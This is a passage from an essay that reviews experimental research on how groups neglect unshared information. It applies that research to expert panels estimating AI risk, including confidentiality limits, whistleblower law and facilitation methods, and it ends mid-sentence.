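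The common knowledge effect does not appear in every group. Myers (2018), in *Political Deliberation, Interest Conflict, and the Common Knowledge Effect*, ran two experiments in which members' interests partly conflicted. In one, 117 students in groups of three chose between two options. They earned money if the group chose correctly, but each also had a financial reason to favour a particular option. Myers found no evidence that a fact had less influence when only one member knew it.

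He suggests that conflicting interests may make people rely less on common knowledge. That could help a panel that includes both AI developers and their critics. But the students had only two facts that helped predict the right option, along with some neutral ones. With so little to remember, they may have been very likely to mention both, in which case the sampling formula would also predict a small gap. The experiment had only 39 groups across three conditions, so it could easily have missed a modest effect.

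### Reading everything and keeping the wrong choice

If groups failed only because people kept facts to themselves or settled too quickly, an organiser could fix this by giving everyone a complete written record and asking them to decide alone. Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt tested essentially this approach in 2003.

Participants first received partial information about the candidates and said which one they preferred. This information favored the right candidate for some participants and a wrong one for the others, as in a hidden profile. Participants then read the complete record of an invented discussion in a group of three. The record contained no group decision, so there was nothing left to disclose and nobody to bargain with. Participants rated how important and accurate each fact was and how strongly it counted for or against a candidate, and then made a final choice.

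Most of the people who had started with misleading information kept their wrong choice. They rated facts that agreed with it more highly than facts that contradicted it, which helps explain why they kept it. Psychologists call this bias in rating preference-consistent evaluation.

People can discount a fact that contradicts their beliefs without being stubborn or dishonest. As Faulmüller and colleagues point out, such a fact is a sign that either it or the belief is wrong, so people examine it more closely. They then find more weaknesses in it than in facts they accepted without much thought. The eight specialists might reasonably ask whether the replica networks had realistic defences, but never ask the same about the benchmark that supports their own estimate.

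The 2003 experiments left some doubt about the cause. Whenever someone in the invented discussion mentioned a shared fact, the others confirmed that they had it too, and in the hidden-profile condition most of these facts supported the wrong candidate. Participants might have been following the group's apparent agreement instead of their own first impression.

Faulmüller and colleagues therefore ran a modified version of the experiment. Students read about three candidates for a professorship and then read a discussion record containing all 35 facts, which together favoured candidate A. The facts that the other members confirmed always favoured B, but the initial information favoured different candidates for different students.

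| Candidate favoured by the first information | Students who finally chose A (correct) | Students who finally chose B | Students who finally chose C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 76% | 16% | 8% |
| B | 38% | 58% | 4% |
| C | 23% | 19% | 58% |

Most students who began with C stayed with it, although the facts that the group had confirmed favoured B and the full set of facts favoured A. They were just as likely to keep their first choice as students who began with B, so first impressions evidently mattered more than the group's confirmation.

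A second experiment removed the discussion record. Students received three lists of facts, one supposedly their own and two from colleagues. Only 25 per cent chose correctly if they read their own list first and stated a preference before seeing the others. Among students who received all three lists at once and had not yet stated a preference, 78 per cent chose correctly. Another group read a single list of all the facts without repetition, and 87 per cent chose correctly.

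The difference between 78 and 87 per cent was not statistically significant, so repetition by itself seems to have done little harm here. Forming an opinion on partial information had a much larger effect. Experts on a risk panel nearly always arrive with such an opinion, because they have been reading about the subject for years.

Faulmüller and colleagues also used the result to ask how much of a group's failure this accounts for. They imagined groups of three whose members all knew every fact and each had a 25 per cent chance of recognising the right answer. What such a group decides depends on its rule:

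- **Majority rule:** at least two of the three must be right, so the chance is 3 × 0.25² × 0.75 + 0.25³, or about 16 per cent.
- **Truth wins:** one correct member convinces the other two, so the chance is 1 − 0.75³, or about 58 per cent.

The second calculation reuses the sampling formula, with p as the chance that a member recognises the answer. Only one of the 15 real groups that discussed the same task (7 per cent) solved it. Preference-consistent evaluation could explain nearly all of that failure if groups follow the majority. But if one correct member can convince the rest, much of the failure must have other causes, such as facts that nobody mentioned.

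The 25 per cent comes from only 4 people out of 16, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 10 and 49 per cent. The best rate a group could achieve might then be below 30 per cent or above 85. The experiment is strong evidence that full disclosure is not enough, but it gives only a rough idea of how much each cause contributes to the failure.

Knowing that others agree can make people less open to new facts. In Rothmund, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2011), *Effects of Consensus Information and Task Demonstrability on Preference-Consistent Information Evaluation*, students sat in groups of four and chose between two applicants for a job at a travel agency. The experimenters then gave them invented feedback, telling some that two of the other three members agreed with them and others that all three disagreed. The students then read three more sheets, supposedly from the other members,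 which together showed that the applicant they had not chosen was better.

Only 22 per cent of students who thought they were in the majority switched to the better applicant, compared with 56 per cent of those who thought they were in the minority and 53 per cent of those who had no feedback. Some students in the minority may have just followed the others, who happened to be right. But students without feedback switched almost as often, so the main effect was that agreement made people worse at using the new facts. Students who thought they were in the majority rated the new facts that supported their choice more favourably, relative to those that contradicted it, than students who thought they were in the minority did.

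The researchers also told half the students that one applicant was demonstrably better, and the other half that the choice was a matter of judgement. Being told there was a right answer made the students evaluate new facts more fairly, but only if they did not know the others' preferences. It did not improve their final choices.

In most hidden profiles, the facts that everyone shares also support everyone's first choice, so it is hard to tell whether they are influential because they are shared or because they fit that choice. Klocke (2007) treats these as two separate biases. In *Präferenzkonsistenz und Geteiltheit von Information als Einflussfaktoren auf Informationsbewertung*, a German study of how people evaluate information, Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2003) found that each has an effect independently of the other. Participants also preferred to discuss and ask for facts that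 fitted their existing preference, so a bias in how people weigh evidence can also affect what they mention.

In an experiment by Greitemeyer and colleagues, groups of three worked through four decisions. In some groups, each member had to argue for every option in turn, whatever they believed. These groups mentioned more of both shared and unshared facts than groups with free discussion. With practice, they mentioned more unshared facts, but their decisions did not improve significantly.

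If the panel of nine ends with an average of 63 per cent, only a record of the discussion would show whether the specialist said nothing about her test or described it fully and persuaded nobody.

### How large the effects are

Three meta-analyses, which combine the results of many experiments, have estimated these effects. In all three, groups favoured shared information, but the results give different impressions of how serious the problem is.

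Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch (2009), in *Information Sharing and Team Performance*, combined 72 studies with 4,795 groups. They used 23 studies of hidden profiles to measure the bias toward shared facts in discussion, expressed as a correlation where zero would mean that groups gave equal time to shared and unshared facts. The correlation was 0.69, a large effect. They convert this to a difference of 1.38 standard deviations, which is twice the correlation. The usual formula, 2r/√(1 − r²), would give about 1.9, so if anything their figure understates the bias.

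The bias was stronger in tasks where the group could not demonstrate that an answer was correct (0.86) than in tasks where it could (0.62). The higher figure comes from only four studies, but it is relevant here because people estimating the chance of a future AI-assisted attack can rarely prove each other wrong during the meeting.

Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch also found that groups that shared more information tended to perform better. The correlation was 0.42 overall and 0.50 when they counted only the sharing of facts that not everyone knew. A correlation of 0.50 corresponds to about a quarter of the variation in performance between groups, which is substantial but leaves plenty of room for other influences, including how people weigh the facts once they hear them. The correlation also varied widely between studies.

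A more reassuring meta-analysis from 2010 combined 45 effects from 20 publications in which researchers controlled which facts were shared. Groups again discussed more shared than unshared information, but this bias was smaller than expected. It was smaller still when groups had few options or less than 30 minutes to talk. Groups with a hidden profile also tended to show less bias than groups choosing between equally attractive options.

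The type of task cannot explain why the 2010 analysis seems more optimistic, because Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch took their figure of 0.69 entirely from hidden profiles, where the 2010 analysis found the bias to be weaker. The standard of comparison may explain part of the disagreement. Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch compared groups with an even split of discussion time, but the sampling formula predicts a very uneven discussion from chance alone. In a group of four, when p is 0.3, it predicts that shared facts are 2.5 times as likely to come up as unshared ones. A real group's bias could be large compared with an even split and still be smaller than the formula predicts.

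The result about time is harder to reconcile with Larson's finding that unshared facts tend to surface late, which implies that longer discussions should reduce the bias. Experimenters may allow more time for complicated tasks, which give people more to remember, and heavier information loads go with a stronger bias. If so, the result would reflect differences between tasks and wouldn't show that shortening a given meeting reduces the bias. Groups may also spend the extra time repeating what they have already said.

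The third meta-analysis, by Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012), covered 65 studies. According to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*, it found that groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely than fully informed groups to reach the best decision.

"Eight times less likely" can refer to probability or to odds, and the loss is large on either reading. In the 1985 experiment, 83 per cent of the fully informed groups chose correctly, compared with 18 per cent of the groups with split facts. Dividing the fully informed groups' probability by eight gives about 10 per cent, whereas dividing their odds by eight gives a probability of about 38 per cent.

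Group decisions can suffer greatly even when the bias in discussion is fairly small. The 2010 analysis measured what groups talked about, but groups can also decide wrongly because they discount facts they have heard. In a hidden profile, a group may also mention most of its unshared facts and still miss the one that would have changed the answer.

Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch also found that teams shared more information when their members were similar to each other (a correlation of 0.22) and when more members could have found the right answer without discussion (0.52). Teams whose members knew different things shared less, even though they had the most to gain from talking. An organiser who recruits a virologist, a security specialist and a machine-learning engineer to widen the panel's knowledge may therefore make it harder for the panel to use that knowledge.

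## Whether the laboratory findings apply to AI risk experts

Most people in these experiments were students. They had read a sheet of facts a few minutes earlier and had nothing to lose by repeating them. The specialist who watched a system break into replica networks knows her test far better than that, but she may have signed an agreement not to talk about it. To conclude from the experiments that her panel will lose important evidence, and that a better procedure could recover it, one has to accept four premises:

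1. Panel members hold facts that matter to the estimate and that other members lack.
2. Those facts point away from the answer that the shared facts suggest.
3. Experts neglect such facts in discussion, as students do.
4. Experts are willing and allowed to disclose them.

Premise 3 has the most direct evidence, although none of it comes from panels on AI risk. Premise 1 has good indirect support. Premise 2 is largely an assumption, and premise 4 is sometimes plainly false. If panel members can't disclose what they know, the panel will lose that evidence however well the meeting is run.

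### Whether panel members know different things

Some people get to test AI systems that others can't. In September 2026 OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold and that it would at first limit the model's strongest capabilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). If a nine-member panel on cyberattacks had met that month with one trusted tester on it, that tester could have known things about the model that the other eight members had no way to find out.

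Developers don't know everything about their own systems either. Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025) describes how OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models for problems that their own tests might have missed. In a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on 5 December, the two companies disclosed that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Before that disclosure, an employee of either company could have sat on a panel believing that only her own colleagues knew of such weaknesses.

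All of this evidence is about what organisations know, and whether it applies to a panel depends on who is on it. Nine academics who read the same papers and have no access to unreleased models may have little to tell each other, and no procedure can surface facts that none of them knows. An organiser could check whether members have different information by asking each of them to list the main facts behind their view before the meeting, then comparing the lists.

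### Whether the private facts point the other way

Nobody deals out facts to a risk panel so as to create a hidden profile, so how often would one arise by chance?

Recall the four experts who began with a 10 per cent chance that a model gives serious uplift towards a biological weapon, and who each had a private finding that tripled the odds. Suppose that each finding could also have come out reassuring, in which case it would have divided the odds by three. This is what happens if a test has a 75 per cent chance of an alarming result when the model gives serious uplift and a 25 per cent chance when it doesn't. The chance that all four come out alarming is:

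0.1 × 0.75⁴ + 0.9 × 0.25⁴ ≈ 0.035

| Alarming findings, out of four | How often this happens | Probability that the pooled evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28.5% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 38.4% | 1.2% |
| 2 | 21.1% | 10% |
| 3 | 8.4% | 50% |
| 4 | 3.5% | 90% |

Only about one panel in 28 would face the hidden profile from the earlier example, where the pooled evidence makes serious uplift more likely than not. In two thirds of cases, the private findings are mostly reassuring, and a panel that ignored them would worry too much. The average of the last column, weighted by how often each row occurs, is still 10 per cent. Neglecting private evidence would therefore make panels less accurate, but not complacent on average.

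This changes if the results that people keep private differ systematically from the ones they publish. Findings in cryptography suggest that they sometimes do. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described two new attacks in detail, neither of which affected any system in use. The December findings did concern cryptography in use, and the companies are not publishing their methods. This is a sensible way to treat dangerous findings, but it makes the public record less alarming than what the companies know.

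Suppose that two of the four findings are reassuring and are published, while the other two are alarming and stay private. The public evidence then supports an estimate of 1.2 per cent. An expert who also knows one of the alarming findings would estimate 3.6 per cent. All four findings together support 10 per cent, so everyone's estimate is too low.

Selection can also make AI look more dangerous than it is. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop complained that developers publicise only their successes, which would make their models look more capable than they are. Experts who know about the selection can allow for it, at least roughly. So premise 2 probably holds for some questions, especially those where the most worrying results are also the most hazardous to publish, but nobody has shown that it holds for AI risk in general.

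### Doctors and board members

Some of the evidence on whether professionals neglect unshared facts comes from medicine, where participants discussed problems from their own field. In *Diagnosing groups*, Larson, Christensen and colleagues (1996) gave teams of three physicians two hypothetical cases to diagnose. The researchers gave some facts about each patient to all three physicians and divided the rest among them. Like student groups, the teams were more likely to discuss the shared facts than the unshared ones, and they raised the shared facts earlier.

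In a second paper, *Diagnosing groups*, Larson, Christensen and colleagues (1998) looked at the diagnoses themselves. Teams were more accurate when they pooled more of their unshared facts, but pooling shared facts made no such difference. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, found the same pattern when groups of three had to work out which of two professors was up for a teaching award. The physicians' team leaders asked more questions than other members and repeated more of the shared facts. They also repeated more of the unshared facts as the discussion went on.

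Christensen, Larson and colleagues (2000), in *Decision Making of Clinical Teams*, tested hidden profiles with 24 teams, each made up of a resident, an intern and a third-year medical student. Each member watched a different version of a videotaped interview with an actor playing a patient. In half of the cases, a fact crucial to the diagnosis appeared on only one tape, and the teams misdiagnosed those cases significantly more often. The review *Collective intelligence in medical decision-making* notes that the participants' experience made no significant difference to accuracy. But even the most senior participants were still in training, so the study doesn't show whether decades of practice would help.

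Coffeng, Van Steenbergen and colleagues (2021), in *Quality of group decisions by board members*, recruited 141 people who make group decisions for a living, all paid board members of Dutch non-profit organisations. In groups of three, they chose one of three candidates for a management job.

| Candidate | On each member's sheet | In the pooled facts |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 strengths, 2 weaknesses | 4 strengths, 6 weaknesses |
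| B (best) | 3 strengths, 3 weaknesses | 7 strengths, 3 weaknesses |
| C | 4 strengths, 2 weaknesses | 4 strengths, 6 weaknesses |

Eight other board members had seen the complete profiles beforehand, and all chose B. Of the 47 groups, 42 reached a unanimous decision, and 8 of those (19 per cent) chose B. The professionals did about as badly as Stasser and Titus's student groups, 18 per cent of which chose the best option when the facts were split among members.

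In 35 groups, at least two members privately preferred the same candidate before the discussion, and 29 of these groups chose that candidate. Only two groups chose B after starting with a single supporter of B, which weakens the hope that one well-informed expert will win the others over. The groups were fairly confident in their choices, but their confidence was unrelated to whether they had chosen well. A panel's satisfaction with its own discussion is therefore poor evidence that it used what its members knew.

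About half of the groups followed a discussion procedure. In some, each member drew a card and had to argue for and against the candidate on it. In others, the group filled in a table of strengths and weaknesses. Three of the 21 groups with a procedure chose candidate B, compared with five of the 21 without one. The difference was not statistically significant, but members who used a procedure thought they had weighed the pros and cons better.

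The board members worked under conditions that few expert panels share. They had ten minutes to memorise their sheets, couldn't take notes, and then had up to 15 minutes to decide. Nobody told them that their sheets differed. By contrast, a virologist on a risk panel already knows her own results well, and she knows that the security specialist next to her has read different things. Coffeng and colleagues also weren't allowed to record the discussions, so they couldn't tell whether members kept facts to themselves, discounted what they heard or forgot what was on their sheets.

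### How much of the failure is bad memory

Lightle, Kagel and Arkes (2009), in *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, argue that imperfect memory explains much of groups' failure to use unshared information. They repeated Stasser and Titus's experiment with 24 students but replaced the descriptions of candidates with ratings of positive, neutral or negative. Each student earned $1 for every positive rating of the candidate their group chose and lost 50 cents for every negative one. Because the ratings determined their pay, the students had no reason to disagree about what made a good candidate.

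In the first three rounds, the students handed back their sheets before the discussion, as in most hidden-profile experiments, and 2 of 18 groups chose the best candidate. In the last two rounds, the students kept their sheets during the discussion, and all 12 groups chose the best candidate.

The sampling formula from the previous section explains why forgetting does so much damage. In a typical round, the best candidate had eight positive ratings, all unshared, and four negative ones that everyone had seen. The main rival had four positive ratings that everyone had seen and four negative ones, all unshared. With every rating on the table, the best candidate was worth $6 and the rival $2. If each of the four members remembers any given rating with probability p, and they tell each other everything they remember, the candidates will on average appear to be worth:

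best candidate = 8p − 2(1 − (1 − p)⁴)

rival = 4(1 − (1 − p)⁴) − 2p

The students remembered about 33.2 per cent of their ratings. At that rate, the best candidate looks worth $1.05 and the rival $2.54. The best candidate looks better only if students remember more than about 58 per cent. A group could therefore be perfectly open and fair-minded and still usually choose the wrong candidate.

A second experiment, with 32 students, used only seven ratings per candidate to make them easier to remember. The students now recalled 85 per cent of their ratings correctly. At that rate, the model predicts that groups will find the best candidate 78 per cent of the time, but they did so in 14 of 40 attempts, or 35 per cent.

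Lightle and colleagues trace most of the gap to the roughly 13 per cent of ratings that students misremembered. Groups corrected 124 of 141 mistakes about shared ratings, because other members had seen the same ratings. Nobody could correct a mistake about an unshared rating. The researchers estimate that groups would have succeeded about 67 per cent of the time if they had corrected unshared mistakes equally often. Biased memory mattered much less, since removing the worst of it would have raised the success rate to 40.5 per cent at most. The groups also used what they heard, since 93 per cent chose a candidate that scored highest, or tied for highest, on their own written checklist.

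This is partly good news for panels that work from documents. The 12 successes out of 12 came after three rounds of practice, and the groups only had to add up plus and minus signs. Faulmüller and colleagues' students also read every fact in writing, but they had to judge for themselves how much each one mattered, and most of those who began with a wrong candidate kept their choice. An expert reading a test report also has to judge how much each fact matters, so documents should help a panel remember the facts but may not help it weigh unwelcome results fairly.

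The documents available at the workshop are also likely to cover the shared information. The organiser's briefing pack will contain the public benchmark scores, while the specialist may be describing her unpublished test from memory. If she forgets that the replica networks had their alarms switched off, nobody can correct her, and the panel will overestimate the risk. Lightle and colleagues suggest having more than one person know the material. If two people each misremember 13 per cent of the facts and their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong about a given fact less than 2 per cent of the time. A panel could do this by letting a second member read the specialist's report before the meeting.

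### Choosing an option and estimating a probability

The doctors, board members and students all had to pick an answer, and the researchers knew whether it was right. AI risk panels, by contrast, mostly estimate the probability of something that has never happened.

A private fact can therefore matter to these panels without reversing their conclusion, because a probability should move a little with every relevant fact. A group choosing between candidates would make the same choice without facts that merely strengthen the case for it, but a panel that missed such facts would give the wrong number. This makes Premise 2 less important for the panels than for the group.

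Failure is also hard to detect when there is no known answer. If a panel estimates a 10 per cent chance of an attack within a year and no attack comes, the estimate may have been accurate or far too high. Coffeng and colleagues could count the groups that chose B, but the organiser of a risk panel has to compare what members knew beforehand with what went into the estimate and the record.

Experts are probably more likely to neglect unshared information when they discuss AI risk, because their questions have no demonstrable answer and the bias in Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch's meta-analysis was stronger in tasks of that kind. Gigone and Hastie's groups gave numerical estimates, but of students' grades, which the researchers could look up. Applying these results to the probability of an AI-assisted epidemic is reasonable but still a guess.

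### Experts who would rather not tell

The discussion so far has assumed that the experts are trying to help but failing. Wittenbaum, Hollingshead and Botero (2004) objected in *From Cooperative to Motivated Information Sharing in Groups* that hidden-profile research usually assumes that group members cooperate. In their view, people choose what to mention, how to put it and whom to tell according to their own goals.

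Experts on a risk panel could plausibly have such goals and pursue them without saying anything false. A company's scientist might describe the tests that her employer's model failed and leave out the one it passed. A campaigner for stricter rules might do the opposite. An academic who depends on a developer for early access to its models might decide that an awkward result needs more checking before he mentions it.

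When someone deliberately withholds a fact, the p in the sampling formula (the chance that they mention it) is close to zero, however long the meeting lasts. Reminding people to share unusual information won't help, because that person already knows the fact is unusual. The anonymity that Delphi offers may help if the person fears colleagues' disapproval, but some facts would identify their source to anyone in the field.

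Myers's experiments are a partial counterexample, since he found no sign that groups neglected private facts when members' interests partly conflicted. But his students risked losing a small payment, while an expert may be risking a career. No one knows how often members of AI risk panels withhold information for their own reasons.

### Experts who are not allowed to tell

Other experts would share what they know but have promised not to. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher, risked nearly $2 million in shares in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong agreement not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that broad confidentiality agreements "block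 us from voicing our concerns". A promise not to criticise a company can restrict an expert on a panel as much as a promise of secrecy, because a high estimate of the danger from the company's model is a criticism of the company.

A specialist may be unable to share unpublished test results because the developer controls them under a contract with the specialist's laboratory, or because the laboratory wants to check them before anyone quotes them. Either restriction could be temporary, and somebody has the power to lift it. Classified material is harder to share, because an expert with a security clearance usually can't discuss it with people who lack one, and the panel's organiser can't give permission.

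People also keep some findings quiet because the details could help an attacker. In these cases, the interests of the panel and the public can conflict. A full account of how a model helped novices past a difficult step in making a virus would be excellent evidence of uplift, but it would also serve as instructions, and each additional reader would increase the chance of a leak.

But a panel can often do without the dangerous details. A member could report that a system broke into eleven of twelve replica networks, which is enough to change an estimate, without revealing how it did so. The other members then can't examine the method, so they have to decide how far to trust the person reporting it.

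### The cryptography findings of December 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI faced this problem with the weaknesses they found in internet cryptography. They reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. In their joint statement, they disclosed that the weaknesses exist and lie in the underlying mathematics, and that the newer post-quantum standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, don't share them. They also said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public. They restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

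Suppose a panel met shortly before the announcement to estimate the chance that AI would find a serious weakness in widely used cryptography by the end of 2027. Eight members estimate 10 per cent. The ninth works for one of the two companies and knows that it has already happened. An honest answer, close to 100 per cent, would give away the secret, while an answer of 10 would mislead the panel. She could decline to answer, but a refusal from someone in her position might also be a clue. Letting experts submit numbers without reasons wouldn't help, because her number alone would reveal the secret.

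The announcement would resolve most of her difficulty, since a panel meeting now could accept that the weaknesses exist. The panel would still lack evidence on other questions. For example, a panel forecasting how fast AI is improving at cryptography would want to know which model found each weakness and when, but the companies are withholding the exact dates.

Outsiders have some confirmation of the discovery. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the US National Security Agency briefed Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, whose chief technical officer, Ollie Whitehouse, said publicly that the discovery was new and valid. A risk panel could similarly have one trusted person examine a restricted finding and report only whether it is valid. This confirmation is more valuable if that person checks the finding independently,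 because otherwise the panel hears the same evidence twice from different people.

### What the law protects in 2026

In the United States, an expert who is thinking of breaking a confidentiality agreement often can't count on the law to protect her. Sayidali and colleagues explain that ordinary whistleblower laws cover people who report violations of the law, but the risks raised in the 2024 letter weren't illegal. They add that an employee fired after raising concerns can rarely prove that the concerns were the reason.

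The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a bill introduced by senators from both parties in May 2025, would forbid employers to punish staff for reporting "AI security vulnerabilities" or "AI violations". Legisletter's *S. 1792*, a summary last updated in June 2026, lists the bill as still in committee. An employee could take a warning to Congress, the Justice Department or her own boss, and if the company retaliated, she could win back her job and twice her lost pay. The bill's sponsor, Senator Chuck Grassley, argues that restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements discourage AI workers from going to the government. His office's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 22 groups signed a letter backing the bill.

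California's Senate Bill 53 protects some employees of frontier AI developers who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Their job must include assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, and they may report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) describes how late amendments narrowed who is covered and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. New York and Illinois have also passed laws on frontier AI, which *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) compares with California's.

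The state laws may not last in their present form. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* covers a bipartisan proposal by two members of Congress to bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". Courts might have to decide whether protection for employees counts as such a law.

The main limitation for a risk panel is that legal protection depends on who receives the information. Neither California's law nor the Senate bill, as summarised, lists a research institute's expert workshop among the recipients. A developer's employee who told the other eight members about a secret test result could therefore breach her contract without the protection she would have had for telling the attorney general. An outside tester who isn't an employee may have no protection in either case. Disclosures to a panel that a government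 authority convenes, or that a company runs internally, might be better protected, depending on who attends.

An organiser can avoid most of these legal questions by asking the owner of the information for permission before the meeting. The developer might agree to let the specialist report her result without the method, or to let the panel discuss it under a separate confidentiality agreement. If the developer refuses, the organiser can at least record that a member had relevant evidence she could not share, provided she is allowed to say so.

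## Facilitated discussion

Suppose the developer lets the laboratory specialist describe her test, and the nine experts meet for an open discussion led by a facilitator. The organisers can choose people who disagree, tell them who knows what and assign someone to argue against the popular view. During the meeting, the facilitator can decide what the panel discusses first and which facts it hears twice. Psychologists have tested most of these measures on hidden profiles. Several got groups to exchange more facts, but fewer improved their decisions.

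### Choosing people who disagree

Schulz-Hardt and colleagues tested whether disagreement helps even when everyone is wrong, in an experiment with 135 groups. Students acted as an airline's selection committee and chose one of four pilots. Candidate C had seven strengths and three weaknesses, while A, B and D each had four strengths and six weaknesses. In the hidden profile, each member's sheet listed four strengths and two weaknesses for A, B and D, but three of each for C. In pretests, 87 per cent of students who saw all the facts chose C, compared with 11 per cent of those who saw only one member's sheet.

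The students studied their sheets for 25 minutes, privately named a favourite and gave the sheets back. The experimenters then used these preferences to form groups of three with the mix of opinions they wanted. They told the groups that each member had some unique information and that one candidate was clearly the best. The groups had no fixed time limit but had to reach a unanimous decision.

| Group before discussion | Number of groups | Groups choosing C |
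|---|---|---|
| Everyone had all the facts | 19 | 100% |
| Hidden profile, all preferred the same wrong candidate | 28 | 7% |
| Hidden profile, members disagreed and all were wrong | 46 | 26% |
| Hidden profile, members disagreed and one preferred C | 42 | 62% |

Groups succeeded about equally often whether one member disagreed with the other two (44 per cent) or all three disagreed with each other (43 per cent).

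The 26 per cent is striking because nobody in those groups began by supporting C, so a vote could never have chosen it. Disagreement seems to have helped mainly by keeping people talking. Groups that disagreed talked for an average of 26 minutes and mentioned 71 per cent of the facts, while groups that agreed from the start talked for 15 minutes and mentioned 54 per cent. One group that agreed mentioned no facts because its members stopped once they found that their preferences matched.

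Students who preferred A had a reason to bring up B's weaknesses, and vice versa. All of those weaknesses were unshared, so arguing could reveal that both candidates were worse than they looked. Groups that disagreed also talked more about C. They mentioned 58 per cent of the facts about C when no member supported C and 77 per cent when they had a supporter of C, compared with 46 per cent in groups that agreed. In the researchers' statistical analysis, the amount of discussion about C accounted for the benefit of disagreement.

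Disagreement made people bring up more facts, both shared and unshared, but it barely changed the balance between them. Groups that agreed repeated shared facts considerably more than unshared ones, and this bias was much weaker in groups that disagreed.

The 62 per cent is encouraging for a lone expert with a good case. If groups always followed the majority, a single supporter of C would never win against two people who agreed on someone else. If a candidate's chances matched their share of supporters, C would win a third of the time. The supporters of C had no more information than anyone else, but the discussion could give them the facts they needed to prove their case.

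The benefit of disagreement is less certain when everyone is wrong. Most groups in which everyone disagreed and was wrong still failed. Twelve of 46 succeeded, against 2 of 28 comparison groups, and that difference was only just statistically significant.

In an earlier experiment, reported in *The dissemination of critical, unshared information in decision‐making groups*, Brodbeck, Kerschreiter and colleagues (2001) had groups of three choose among three candidates for a professorship. Half of the groups in which each member preferred a different candidate chose correctly, compared with 5 per cent of groups with a lone dissenter and none of the groups that agreed. But with only three candidates, every group whose members all disagreed included someone who already preferred the right one. The success could have come from having that supporter rather than from the disagreement, so the later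 experiment added a fourth candidate.

By contrast, Stasser and Titus's conflict condition did no better than their consensus condition in 1985. But Schulz-Hardt and colleagues point out that members' actual preferences matched the intended pattern in at most 15 of 57 groups. The 1985 design also set two members against two others. No group in the later experiment was evenly split, so a panel divided into two equal camps might behave differently.

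The Dutch board members are a more troubling exception. In seven of Coffeng and colleagues' groups, each member preferred a different one of the three candidates, so one member preferred the best. None of the seven groups chose that candidate. If the true success rate were 50 per cent, as in Brodbeck and colleagues' experiment, all seven would fail less than 1 per cent of the time. Of all 16 groups in which exactly one member preferred the best candidate, two chose correctly.

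The board members had at most 15 minutes to talk, whereas the students who disagreed took 26 minutes on average. Nobody had told the board members that their facts differed. A lone expert may therefore need more time, and listeners who expect her to know something they don't. Those two differences may not explain the whole gap, but an organiser can easily allow more time and tell participants that they have different information.

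The specialist who estimates 90 per cent while eight colleagues estimate 60 is also more outnumbered than anyone in these groups of three. An organiser who knows candidates' views in advance could invite a second person with a high estimate. But disagreement makes meetings longer and can damage working relationships.

### Telling the panel who knows what

Warning people that their information may differ doesn't seem to be enough. Stasser and Titus gave their students this warning in 1985, and most groups whose members held different facts still failed. A more specific announcement worked better in Stasser, Stewart and Wittenbaum (1995), *Expert Roles and Information Exchange During Discussion*. Groups of three read about a murder and had to identify the culprit. Together, the members had all the clues, but each member's version left out some important ones.

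In some groups, the researchers told everyone which member had extra clues about which suspect. These groups mentioned more of the unshared clues and were more likely to identify the culprit. In other groups, they told each member only about their own extra clues, and this had neither benefit. This suggests that the listeners' knowledge matters as well as the speaker's. If the others know that someone has extra clues about a suspect, they can ask for them, and they have less reason to dismiss an unfamiliar clue as a mistake.

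In an experiment described on Social Science Space, one member of each group had more information than the rest about a fictional company, and researchers varied how many members knew who this expert was. Groups discussed unique information much more thoroughly when a majority knew than when half or fewer did. An organiser should therefore tell the whole panel about an expert's experience, rather than only a few members.

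Job titles already indicate some of what each member knows. Everyone on a mixed panel knows to ask the virologist about cell cultures. But if four members are security specialists, their titles won't show that one of them has watched a system break into replica networks. Greitemeyer and colleagues raise the practical objection that before a real meeting, hardly anyone knows which information is shared. The organiser would have to ask each member beforehand what relevant work they have done or seen, and whether the others may know about it.

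Another option is to give members different jobs. The National Communication Association's *Why Can't Groups Focus on New Information?* (2009) reports that dividing a group into a decision-maker and advisers may make it pay more attention to unique information. On a risk panel, one person could question the others and then give the estimate. The result would depend heavily on that person's judgement, which is a serious drawback when the panel is meant to draw on several experts.

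### Assigned advocates

If real disagreement helps, an organiser might try to create it by assigning people positions to defend. Greitemeyer and colleagues tested this in their experiment with four consecutive decisions. In the advocacy groups, each of the three members argued for a different option for three minutes. They then swapped options twice, so everyone defended all three. Without rotation, a member assigned to defend option B would have had no chance to mention a weakness they knew it had.

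The advocacy groups mentioned 44 per cent of the unshared facts (about 12 of the 27 in each decision), compared with 38 per cent (about 10) in free discussion. They also mentioned more of the shared facts (76 per cent against 69), but their decisions were not significantly better. Across both kinds of group, only 7 per cent of attempts to solve a hidden profile succeeded.

The distribution of facts helps explain why two more of them made so little difference. The best option had nine strengths, all unshared, and three weaknesses that everyone knew. The most tempting wrong option had six strengths that everyone knew and six weaknesses, all unshared. If these options' facts came up at the average rates, the strengths minus the weaknesses mentioned in an advocacy group would be:

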